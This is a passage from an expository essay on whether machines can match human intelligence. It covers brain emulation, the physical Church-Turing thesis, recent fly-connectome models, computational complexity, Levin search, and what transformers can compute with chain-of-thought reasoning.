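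Critics can also object to a machine's mechanism rather than its behaviour. Penrose considered a computer that contained only a list of theorems. He allowed that it might by chance reproduce a mathematician's output, but objected that it would have no understanding and no way of deciding which statements are true. Aaronson replies that this abandons the original challenge, which was to name something that people can do and computers cannot. He adds that if we have to look inside the machine to judge whether it understands, computability theory is the wrong tool, because it deals only with whether a machine exists that gives the right outputs. Šekrst and Skansi have some sympathy with Penrose's intuition, and say that a giant table computes answers without really solving problems. That is a fair description of the table, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could match human performance.

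The remaining possibility is that computers could imitate people in principle but not efficiently. Aaronson suggests that Penrose would have done better to speculate that any program able to pass for a human in conversation must use resources that grow exponentially with the conversation's length, so that nothing much better than the giant table is possible. If that were true, no computer that could fit in the observable universe could imitate a person for long, even though the behaviour is computable. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for this in 2011, and it looks much less plausible now that language models hold fluent conversations far longer than 6,000 characters with programs that fit on ordinary disks. Brains are also small compared with the table, with about 10<sup>11</sup> nerve cells and 10<sup>14</sup> connections, so a defender of the speculation would have to explain how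 brains do with so few resources what computers could do only with astronomically more.

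## The computable branch: can a computer simulate a brain?

People who place human intelligence on the computable branch usually have a brain simulation in mind. They argue that the brain is a physical object and computers can simulate physical objects, so a computer can simulate a brain. A close enough simulation would respond much as a person does, and its size would depend on the size of the brain. A lookup table could in principle also reproduce everything a person might say in a conversation, but its size would depend on the number of possible conversations, and nobody could ever build one.

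This reasoning relies on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which is less secure than the classical thesis about people following rules.

### What physics allows

Nielsen points out in *Interesting problems* that Turing's analysis of human calculators leaves open whether nature contains a process that no Turing machine can simulate. If it does, engineers might be able to use it to build a device that computes more than any Turing machine can.

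In 1985 Deutsch proposed starting from physics instead. Every computation happens in a physical device, so the laws of physics determine what devices can compute. His principle was that a universal machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate any physical system of finite size. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject how others use this principle. By their account, Deutsch showed that a classical Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, and he described a universal quantum computer that could.

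The word "perfectly" explains much of the difference. A Turing machine can only approximate a quantity that varies smoothly, and it needs a source of random numbers to imitate the random results of quantum measurements. But it can calculate the probabilities of those results to as many digits as anyone wants, and the two-branch argument requires only a simulation as close as desired. By that standard, a quantum computer's only advantage is speed, though that advantage could be enormous. An ordinary computer may need 2<sup>300</sup> numbers (about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>) to describe 300 particles that can each be in two states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

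Deutsch's principle is still a conjecture, and Nielsen explains that whether it holds depends on the physical theory. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that colliding billiard balls could carry out ordinary computations, and other work suggests, with some caveats, that Turing machines can simulate all of Newtonian physics. Nielsen, writing nearly twenty years after Deutsch's paper, knew of no seriously proposed theory that violated the principle. But as far as he knew, the question was still open for the standard model of particle physics and for general relativity, and physicists do not yet have a final theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics.

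Deutsch is more confident. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that artificial general intelligence "must be possible" because a program can emulate whatever physical objects do, in arbitrarily fine detail, given enough time and memory. Searle had objected that people once compared the mind to steam engines and telegraphs, and that the computer is just the latest metaphor. Deutsch replies that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics and so is not a metaphor. He did not mean this as a forecast, and wrote in the same essay that the field had made no progress whatever in sixty years.

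If Nielsen is right about the open questions, "follows from the known laws" is too strong. But the argument about brains doesn't need a principle that covers black holes. A brain is a warm, wet object at ordinary pressure, and ordinary computers already run approximate versions of the quantum theory that chemists use for such objects. Someone who thinks the brain can't be simulated has to say that it depends on some other physics, as Penrose does.

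### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers sets out the case in three premises.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be artificial intelligence.

The conclusion is that artificial intelligence, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human, will exist "before long" (within centuries) unless something stops people from using their abilities. This is a stronger claim than the two-branch argument, which requires only that an emulation be possible, not that it arrive by a certain date.

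Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every organ besides the brain appears to fit that description. A dualist could reply that a non-physical mind intervenes in the brain and changes what it does. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this version. He adds that people might be able to emulate or create even a non-physical process, though he doesn't think this is obvious. The dualist's view also implies that some nerve cells behave in ways physics cannot explain, which nobody has observed.

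The third premise is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. Some critics thought this left out the body and culture, which they considered essential to intelligence. Chalmers replies that engineers could put the emulation in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings too. Either option would take more resources, but the argument would stay the same.

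The second premise is the hardest to defend, because it combines the physical Church-Turing thesis with a prediction about human achievement. In support of the prediction, Chalmers says it is more than likely that by 2100 we will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third century for the body and environment. He admits that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" are not science. Landgrebe and Smith also think that the brain is entirely physical, but they deny that anyone could ever obtain the equations and measurements that an emulation would need. They do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if we had them.

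### Precision, chaos and quantum effects

A computer has to round off the smoothly varying quantities in a brain. Cockshott and Michaelson's slider suggests that warm, noisy nerve cells hold only a limited number of reliable digits, so a computer could make the rounding error in any one step much smaller than the brain's own noise. The difficulty is that small errors may grow. In a chaotic system, a difference of ε between two starting points becomes roughly

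εe<sup>λt</sup>

after a time t, where λ measures how fast nearby paths separate. Suppose that differences grow tenfold every second. A simulation that starts with an error of 10<sup>−20</sup> will be completely wrong about the details after about 20 seconds, and each extra digit of accuracy buys only one more second. If brains are chaotic in this way, no feasible simulation could predict what a particular person will be thinking next Tuesday.

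An emulation doesn't have to predict this, as long as it behaves like a typical brain, or like one the person could have had after a slightly different breakfast. Similarly, a climate model can produce realistic winters without forecasting the weather on a given day.

A theorem about some chaotic systems partly supports the idea that an inexact emulation would still behave like a brain. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) describes this theorem, the shadowing lemma, according to which a computed path that drifts from its intended target still follows a true path from a slightly different starting point. However, the lemma applies to a special class of chaotic systems, and nobody has shown that the brain belongs to it. *Dual Computational Horizons* also argues that no finite computation can prove that the match will last indefinitely. The idea is therefore plausible but unproved.

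Some errors would matter. Landgrebe and Smith observe that psychoactive substances impair thinking even though they disturb only part of the brain's functioning. An emulation that got the strength of one type of connection wrong throughout the brain might be permanently impaired, as if drunk. More accurate measurements could correct a systematic error like this. Tiny random errors are more like the noise that healthy brains cope with all the time.

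Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would produce only one trajectory of a "non-ergodic" system, in which a single history need not resemble the average over many possible histories. The simulation would therefore not be a predictive model of an open environment. That seems right, but a human life also follows a single trajectory. Mathematicians prove theorems without being able to predict their own futures or anyone else's, and an emulation of a mathematician could do the same.

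Quantum mechanics raises the cost of simulation more than it threatens computability. An isolated quantum system changes according to

ψ(t) = e<sup>−iHt/ħ</sup> ψ(0)

where ψ is the state of the system, H is the Hamiltonian, which represents the energies of the particles and the forces between them, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Given H and the starting state, an ordinary computer can work out the later state as precisely as anyone wants. (A brain constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, so the calculation would have to include some of those as well.) Landgrebe and Smith put the number of interacting particles in a brain at roughly 10<sup>26</sup>. Since 300 particles can already be too many, a complete quantum simulation on an ordinary computer is possible only in principle.

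A feasible emulation would have to leave out most of the brain's physical detail, much as engineers simulate the air flowing over a wing without following each molecule. This simplification would fail if thinking depended on delicate quantum states spread across the brain. Deutsch writes that he and most other researchers in the quantum theory of computation doubt that quantum computing explains the brain's special abilities. If they are wrong, emulation might need a large quantum computer, but intelligence would still be computable. It would be non-computable only if the brain relied on new, non-computable physics of the kind Penrose proposes.

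### Does undecidability make physics non-algorithmic?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that physics must have a non-algorithmic layer. They treat a finished theory of quantum gravity, which would explain how space and time arise, as a formal system with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for drawing conclusions. Because the theory would have to be consistent and able to express arithmetic, Gödel's incompleteness theorem would apply, and some true statements in the theory's language would have no proof within it. Alfred Tarski's theorem implies that the theory also could not define truth for its own statements. They also cite Gregory Chaitin's result that a formal system has a limit on what it can prove about complexity.

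They conclude that a complete account of nature needs a "truth predicate" that certifies true statements no algorithm could list, and they think this predicate operates in the physical world. A simulation runs an algorithm, so it would leave out that part of physics, and they argue that the universe cannot be a simulation for this reason. If they are right, the physical Church-Turing thesis is false.

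The argument draws on results about undecidable questions in physics. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every quantum material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next one up. There is also no algorithm that can determine, for every system of many particles, whether it will settle into thermal equilibrium.

Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that Faizal and colleagues confuse what a theory can prove with what a process can do. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of squares that are either alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually settle down. Yet any laptop can compute each generation from the last for as long as it keeps running. Undecidability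 would prevent a simulation of nature only if nature's next step depended on the answer to an undecidable question.

This reply seems decisive against the argument that incompleteness makes simulation impossible. The result about energy gaps also concerns idealised materials of unlimited size, whereas a brain is finite. But Redden goes too far in using the Church-Turing thesis to rule out physical hypercomputers, because the classical thesis doesn't cover them and the physical thesis is the claim in dispute. It is enough to say that nobody has found a physical process that computes what a Turing machine can't.

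Faizal and colleagues also rely on the Lucas-Penrose argument from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians grasp truths no algorithm could reach. They cite it to show that non-algorithmic understanding is possible. They therefore assume that human thought belongs on the non-computable branch and give no independent reason to put it there.

### How far emulation has got

Researchers have not yet produced a faithful emulation of any animal's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for models that match a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have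 the memory or report that it was missing.

An emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring (a connectome), recordings of its activity, and a model that combines the two. The table shows progress for four animals. Most of its entries come from Zanichelli and colleagues, but the larger fly count comes from Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026) and the mouse total from Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

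| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, in about ten individuals | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain; 166,700 in the central nervous system | Whole central nervous system | Whole-brain models of feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Detailed models of pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
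| Human | About 10<sup>11</sup> | About one cubic millimetre of cortex; 104 neurons fully checked | Test runs near human scale, with simplified neurons |

Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its wiring, because the animal has to be alive. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to tell single cells apart. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's nervous system.

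The fruit fly offers the best test of how much wiring alone can explain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain with about 50 million connections. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains how simple the model was. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying the number of contacts between the two cells by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Even so, stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated its feeding circuit, and stimulating the touch neurons on its antennae activated its grooming circuit.

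The company Eon Systems has given two figures for this model's accuracy. Its announcement, which appears in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, gives 95 per cent for predicting motor behaviour, while Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports 91 per cent from an explanation by Eon's Michael Andregg. Both figures apply only to the few responses the model deals with, not to everything a fly does.

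In March 2026 Eon connected the model to a virtual body with 87 joints. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have emulated a complete fly brain. In a video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off imaginary dust, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited system than the publicity suggested. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual senses to the brain model and sends the activity of a few output neurons to the body, whereas real flies have more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Separate controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking, and what the virtual fly sees has little effect on what it does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

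Neuroscientists were sceptical. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that many specialists had thought such an upload was decades away, and that some asked how the brain could control the body without a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd experiment, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*.

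In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the roundworm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly. They randomly assigned signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of six legs. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly wired network would have worked just as well as the worm's neurons, because all the learning happened in the artificial network.

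The sphinx shows that a model with the wrong brain can still behave realistically, so realistic behaviour alone doesn't show that a brain has been emulated. Eon's video is therefore weak evidence that the fly's wiring produced what viewers saw, especially the walking. The sphinx doesn't undermine the two-branch argument, which requires only that a machine can match the performance, because a computer reproduced a fly's walk without copying the fly's brain.

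The maps are improving quickly. The wiring of the male fly's central nervous system, released in 2026, includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the body. Enthusiasts soon used it to play video games, though Mineault reports that the maker of one demonstration admitted to overtraining it on a single track. He concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". Another map, published in Nature in June 2026, traces how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that this map challenges the idea of central control of behaviour, so an emulation of the brain alone may leave out something important.

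Asimov Press cites a 2023 estimate that a complete wiring map of the mouse brain would take 17 years and cost at least $7 billion. Its author now thinks that new ways of enlarging tissue, colouring neurons and checking the tracing could reduce this to about five years and $100 million, and expects a human emulation "likely in the next few decades". A wiring map would still not show the strength of each connection or the properties of each cell. Researchers have had a map of the worm's 302 neurons since 1986, but it has not been enough to emulate the worm faithfully.

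The known obstacles are mostly missing measurements, along with the memory and communication speed computers would need to simulate a mammal's brain. Nobody has traced a failure to an uncomputable process, but current models are so incomplete that such a process would be very hard to detect. The case for the computable branch therefore still rests more on physics than on emulations.

### "A simulated storm is not wet"

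Searle used the difference between a storm and its simulation to ask why a simulation of thinking should actually think. He and the philosopher Ned Block argue that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers holds instead that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the inner aspects of a mind, such as consciousness and understanding. But his emulation argument doesn't depend on this view, because it concerns only what the system can do.

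*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections to digital consciousness by whether each one concerns a system's inputs and outputs, the algorithm it uses, or the physical material that runs the algorithm. This helps to separate consciousness from capability. If consciousness requires a particular electromagnetic field or living cells, a digital emulation of a brain might feel nothing and still prove every theorem that the original could. The same is true if consciousness requires analog processing, provided that a digital machine can produce the same results. Only objections about inputs and outputs challenge the claim that a machine can match the brain's capabilities. One of these, that minds do something non-computable, belongs to the second branch.

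A simulated storm also doesn't get anyone wet partly because it isn't connected to any equipment. If engineers linked it to pumps and fans, it could soak people in the street. An emulated brain needs much less equipment to affect the world, and might need only a robot arm even to perform surgery.

The comparison with the storm is more persuasive for capabilities that may include an inner state. An emulation might console you with exactly the words a good friend would use, but you might want someone who actually feels sorry. The emulation can console you if that means saying things that help, but if it means sharing your sadness, the answer depends on whether an emulation can be conscious, which the two-branch argument doesn't settle.

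## How much time is enough?

Turing's machine for listing proofs is useless in practice because the number of possible proofs grows far too quickly with their length. A practical machine needs a method whose running time stays manageable as problems get bigger.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed for a problem grow with its size, usually written n. In multiplication, n might be the number of digits in each number. The method children learn at school takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps, because each digit of one number is multiplied by each digit of the other. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps. The table shows how long each would take on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

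| n | Time for n<sup>2</sup> steps | Time for 2<sup>n</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster would let the n<sup>2</sup> method handle problems about 32 times as large in the same time, but it would add only about ten to n for the 2<sup>n</sup> method.

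An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>. Computer scientists usually call such algorithms efficient and exponential ones inefficient, though these labels don't always fit. Aaronson points out that an exponential algorithm taking 1.00000001<sup>n</sup> steps would be much faster in practice than a polynomial one taking n<sup>10,000</sup>. But he adds that real algorithms rarely have running times like these, and that the two categories have matched practical experience well.

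P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. Šekrst and Skansi imagine a conference with beds for only 100 of its 400 philosophers, and a list of pairs who don't get along. A computer can check a proposed guest list instantly by looking up its 4,950 pairs. But there are about 10<sup>96</sup> possible guest lists, so nobody could check them all.

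P equals NP if every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly also has a quick method for finding them. Aaronson compares this to a world in which anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could compose one. He and nearly all other complexity theorists assume that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would provide one for all. They include the philosophers' beds and satisfiability (SAT), the problem of determining whether any row of a formula's truth table comes out true.

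### Gödel's letter

Proof search raises the same question. In a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked how fast a machine could determine whether a formula has a proof of a given length (*Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, 1956). This problem is computable, unlike the decision problem that Church and Turing had shown to be unsolvable, because only finitely many strings of symbols have a given length and a machine can check each of them.

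The search is still hopeless. Aaronson takes a proof of 1,000 binary digits, or only about 125 characters of ordinary text. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> candidates, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. If every atom in the observable universe could check 10<sup>24</sup> of them each second, the search would take more than 10<sup>189</sup> years. Aaronson says the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a real computer could finish.

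Gödel wanted to know whether a much better method existed. He let φ(n) be the number of steps the best possible machine needs in the hardest case when the proof has n symbols. If φ(n) grew only like n or n<sup>2</sup>, he wrote, machines could entirely replace the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. One would pick a very large n, and if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

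He thought such slow growth "entirely possible". The only lower limit he knew was that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n, and mathematicians had found equally dramatic shortcuts for other problems. He also asked how quickly one could determine whether a number is prime. His optimism was justified on that question, because mathematicians have since found a polynomial-time algorithm.

Proof search is NP-complete, so most researchers now expect that there is no fast algorithm for it. Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that Gödel's letter to von Neumann came to light around 1989 and can be seen as the first statement of the P versus NP question. If P equalled NP, and the exponents in the running time were small, a computer could find every proof of reasonable length in a reasonable time. Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics would then be fulfilled in practice,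 even though Church and Turing had refuted it in principle.

Recent results show that expert opinion about such limits can be wrong. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3SAT, a version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables, and it states that the time needed must grow exponentially. Hundreds of papers used it to argue that other problems were hard. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly

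exp(n / √log n)

where n is the number of variables. This is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. With a million variables, √log n is only about 3.7 (using natural logarithms), so the exponent is still enormous. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its own refutation hours later, with a warning that the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice.

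Other results support the view that some problems really are hard. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Aaronson then felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

### A program that is nearly as fast as any other

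A single general program can solve any problem with checkable solutions almost as fast as the best program for that problem, though "almost" is rather misleading here. The computer scientist Leonid Levin discovered such a program in the 1970s. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, introduces the idea with two algorithms, A and B. If you don't know which is faster, you can run them side by side and stop when either finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

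Levin's search does the same with every possible program. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simple version that puts the programs in a numbered list and runs them in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets half the steps, program 2 a quarter, program 3 an eighth. Levin's own version shares out the time by length, so that a program of ℓ binary digits gets a fraction 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> of it. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it, and it stops at the first correct one. The total time is at most

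2<sup>ℓ</sup> × t

where ℓ is the length of the best program and t is the time that program takes, including the check.

The factor 2<sup>ℓ</sup> doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so complexity theorists can treat it as a constant. So if some polynomial-time algorithm can complete every solvable Sudoku puzzle of any size, then Levin's search, which we already know how to write, can also do so in polynomial time.

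The constant makes Levin's search useless. If the best program takes one second to run and is 20 binary digits long, the search takes up to 12 days. For a 100-digit program that also takes one second, the limit is about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years. Useful programs often have millions of digits.

Hutter reduced the factor to 5. His method searches through formal proofs for one that certifies a faster program, then switches to that program. It also works for problems whose answers are hard to check. But searching for the proof adds a fixed number of steps, more than 2<sup>L</sup>, where L is the length of the proof in binary digits.

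One of Hutter's examples is multiplying two square grids of numbers (matrices) with n rows each. The ordinary method takes about 2n<sup>3</sup> operations. Another method grows like n<sup>2.81</sup>, but Hutter reported in 2002 that nobody used it in practice, because its constant was so large that the ordinary method was faster for every realistic n. Root.cz reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is 2.25. Since the proof is formal, Hutter's program could in principle have found it. The program therefore had very nearly the best possible growth rate 24 years before anyone knew that rate, although nobody could have run it long enough to benefit.

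Levin's and Hutter's results therefore provide little support for a feasible version of line 2. They also suggest what a practical problem-solver needs, which is some knowledge of where to look. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove that the greatest possible speed-up from past data is given by

log speed-up = I(h : D)

where I(h : D) is the amount of information that the solution h shares with the data D. Measured in binary digits, each shared digit can halve the search. Suppose a proof requires 50 choices between two options. Guessing at random would succeed once in about 10<sup>15</sup> attempts. A mathematician or program whose experience made each choice right 90 per cent of the time would succeed once in about 200. How a machine could acquire such knowledge is a question about learning, which computability alone does not settle.

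### Aaronson's challenge to the sceptic

Aaronson argues that the question to ask about machine intelligence is which problems are efficiently computable, rather than which are computable, because nearly every problem that people want to solve is computable. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. Because of the lookup table, someone who thinks that no computer could pass this test has to make a claim about the resources required. The natural claim, which Aaronson recommended to Penrose, is that these resources grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

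Aaronson allows the sceptic two alternatives. The sceptic can concede that a machine might pass every such test but deny that it would have a mind, as Searle does. Or the sceptic can suppose that an efficient program exists but that finding it would take an astronomical amount of work, a possibility Aaronson credits to the mathematician Gil Kalai.

Nobody can currently prove Aaronson's exponential claim. Complexity theorists find it very hard to show that a task needs a lot of time, even when they can define the task exactly. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, challenged readers to show that SAT has no algorithm taking about n<sup>2</sup> steps, a much easier problem than P ≠ NP, and predicted that they would fail. Conversation has no exact definition, so a proof about it is even less likely.

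If people could solve large NP-complete problems quickly, this would strongly suggest that they can do something computers can't do efficiently. But Aaronson sees no sign that people can solve them. Anyone with that ability should also be able to find the prime factors of enormous numbers, and people are much worse at this than computers.

He also considers whether people might have a more specialised advantage. Writing great poetry might be hard in a different way from mathematical problems, so that no efficient program could even recognise a great poem. Or people might be unusually good at spotting patterns in certain search problems. His example is the pigeonhole principle, by which 1,001 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. People see this at once, but standard SAT programs, given the same problem as a long logical formula, try one arrangement of pigeons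 after another without detecting the overall reason they all fail.

The example shows a weakness in those SAT programs, but a different program could count the pigeons. In 2011 Aaronson suggested proving Fermat's last theorem and designing faster algorithms as tasks where people might keep such an advantage. The October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a faster algorithm designed by an AI system. That removes one of the more plausible examples of a human advantage, though people might still have one elsewhere.

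### Hard problems and good enough answers

A cruder objection is that intelligence involves NP-complete problems, which computers can't solve efficiently, so machine intelligence will always be limited. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes a version from the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who wrote that people able to work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in this sense, and computers play both better than any human.

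The objection fails mainly because the same limits apply to people. If P ≠ NP, no ordinary computer can solve every large scheduling problem exactly in a reasonable time, but presumably no human scheduler can either, so a machine doesn't need to do this to match human performance.

The theorems also concern the worst case, while most real problems are easier. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams says that SAT is "solved all the time in practice", even though nobody knows how to solve its worst cases much faster than 2<sup>n</sup>. Engineers use SAT programs to check chip and software designs. Some of Gwern's examples have more than a million variables.

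Approximate answers are often good enough too. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of places. Gwern reports that researchers have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route by 2007 that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the best possible one, which is close enough for a delivery company.

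Approximation helps less in mathematics, though, because a proof that is 99.95 per cent correct may be worthless. Mathematicians manage by choosing their problems. They leave most hard questions unanswered and are judged by the ones they settle. A machine can choose its problems too. The limits matter more when an opponent chooses the problem, as in cryptography, where code designers look for problems that are hard to solve.

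### What the brain shows about cost

The best evidence that human-level performance is possible with modest resources is the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses roughly 20 watts of power. Proving theorems and holding conversations therefore can't in themselves require astronomical resources.

Even if a digital computer can do everything a human brain can, it may need far more operations. Aaronson's sceptic could say that computers need exponentially many operations to imitate the brain. As a baseline, suppose that each of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> connections passes on ten signals a second, and that a computer needs one operation to imitate each signal. The simulation would need 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Šekrst and Skansi report that the Fugaku supercomputer reached about 400 times that speed in 2020. If each signal took 1,000 operations instead, the simulation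 would need between two and three Fugakus.

These figures are guesses, and the computation required could be much greater if the chemistry inside each cell matters. But adding detail usually multiplies the computation by a large number without making it grow exponentially. The main exception is a brain that relies on widespread quantum effects. Without those, the claim of exponential growth has no obvious physical basis.

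### Language models: one pass or many

Modern language models provide a different test, since they work nothing like a brain simulation. They use a network design called the transformer. To produce each word (or piece of a word), the network passes the text so far through a fixed series of layers, perhaps a hundred. In each layer, it does some arithmetic at every position in the text, using information from earlier positions. It can do this for all the positions at the same time, which makes transformers fast to train but limits a single pass to a fixed number of steps that depend on one another, however long the problem is.

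William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that if the network stores its numbers with a precision that grows slowly, like the logarithm of the text's length, a single pass can compute nothing beyond what a simple kind of circuit can. The circuit has a fixed number of layers, and each of its switches only tests whether enough of its inputs are on.

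Suppose someone shuffles five cups on a table, and a list describes each shuffle. A person can work out the final order by going down the list and updating the order after each shuffle. Complexity theorists have long suspected that the kind of fixed-depth circuit that can simulate one pass of a transformer can't solve this problem for lists of every length. If they are right, a transformer can't do it in one pass either, although it may manage short lists.

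The limit disappears if the model can write down its work. Each new word becomes part of the text that the next pass reads, so the model can write the order of the cups after the first shuffle, use that to work out the order after the second, and so on. AI researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that transformers can solve tasks like the cups if the number of intermediate words grows in proportion to the length of the problem. If the number can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on the text, they can simulate any Turing machine.

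The network simulates the Turing machine by writing one word for each step, and it uses this text in place of the tape. Each word records which symbol the machine has just written, which way it moved and which condition it is now in. To find out what is on the square under the scanner, the network adds up the moves to get the scanner's position, then looks back for the symbol written the last time the scanner was there.

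This requires idealised conditions. The text must grow without limit, and the network must pick out exactly the right earlier position. It also needs numbers precise enough to tell the positions apart, which takes 20 binary digits for a text of a million words. An earlier proof, published by Jorge Pérez and colleagues in 2019, used numbers of unlimited precision, which no physical device can store. A real model has fixed precision and a maximum text length, so strictly speaking it isn't universal. Neither is a laptop, because its memory is limited. A model that can save files and read them again has much more memory to work with.

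A more serious limitation is that these theorems concern what some setting of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can do. Merrill and Sabharwal chose theirs by hand to imitate a Turing machine, and a network with those weights would contain no knowledge of English or mathematics. The theorems do not imply that training on human writing would produce anything similar. A trained model also makes mistakes. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, its chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error is about one in 22,000.

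Trained models don't usually behave like Turing machines anyway. Achille and Soatto show a chain of thought that finds the largest solution of

x<sup>3</sup> + 5x<sup>2</sup> − 74x + 120 = 0

The model recalls a theorem that limits the whole-number solutions to the factors of 120, positive or negative. It tries 1, −1 and 2, finds that 2 works, and then factorises what remains to get the other two solutions, −12 and 5. The text mixes instructions, results and comments, and each step depends on the one before. Achille and Soatto therefore treat the process as a system that moves at random from one state to the next, with training determining how likely each move is. They show that such a system can still be a universal problem-solver, in Levin's sense, if its answers can be checked. In this example, recalling the theorem made the search much shorter.

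### How much thinking longer helps

Since late 2024, AI companies have trained models to write long chains of thought before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published detailed results for one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in January 2025. During training, its score on the 2024 questions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and its chains of thought grew much longer. The gain could have come from longer thinking, better thinking or both. In a cleaner test, DeepSeek kept the trained model the same, collected 64 answers to each question and took the most common one. This raised the score to 86.7 per cent but took 64 times as much computation.

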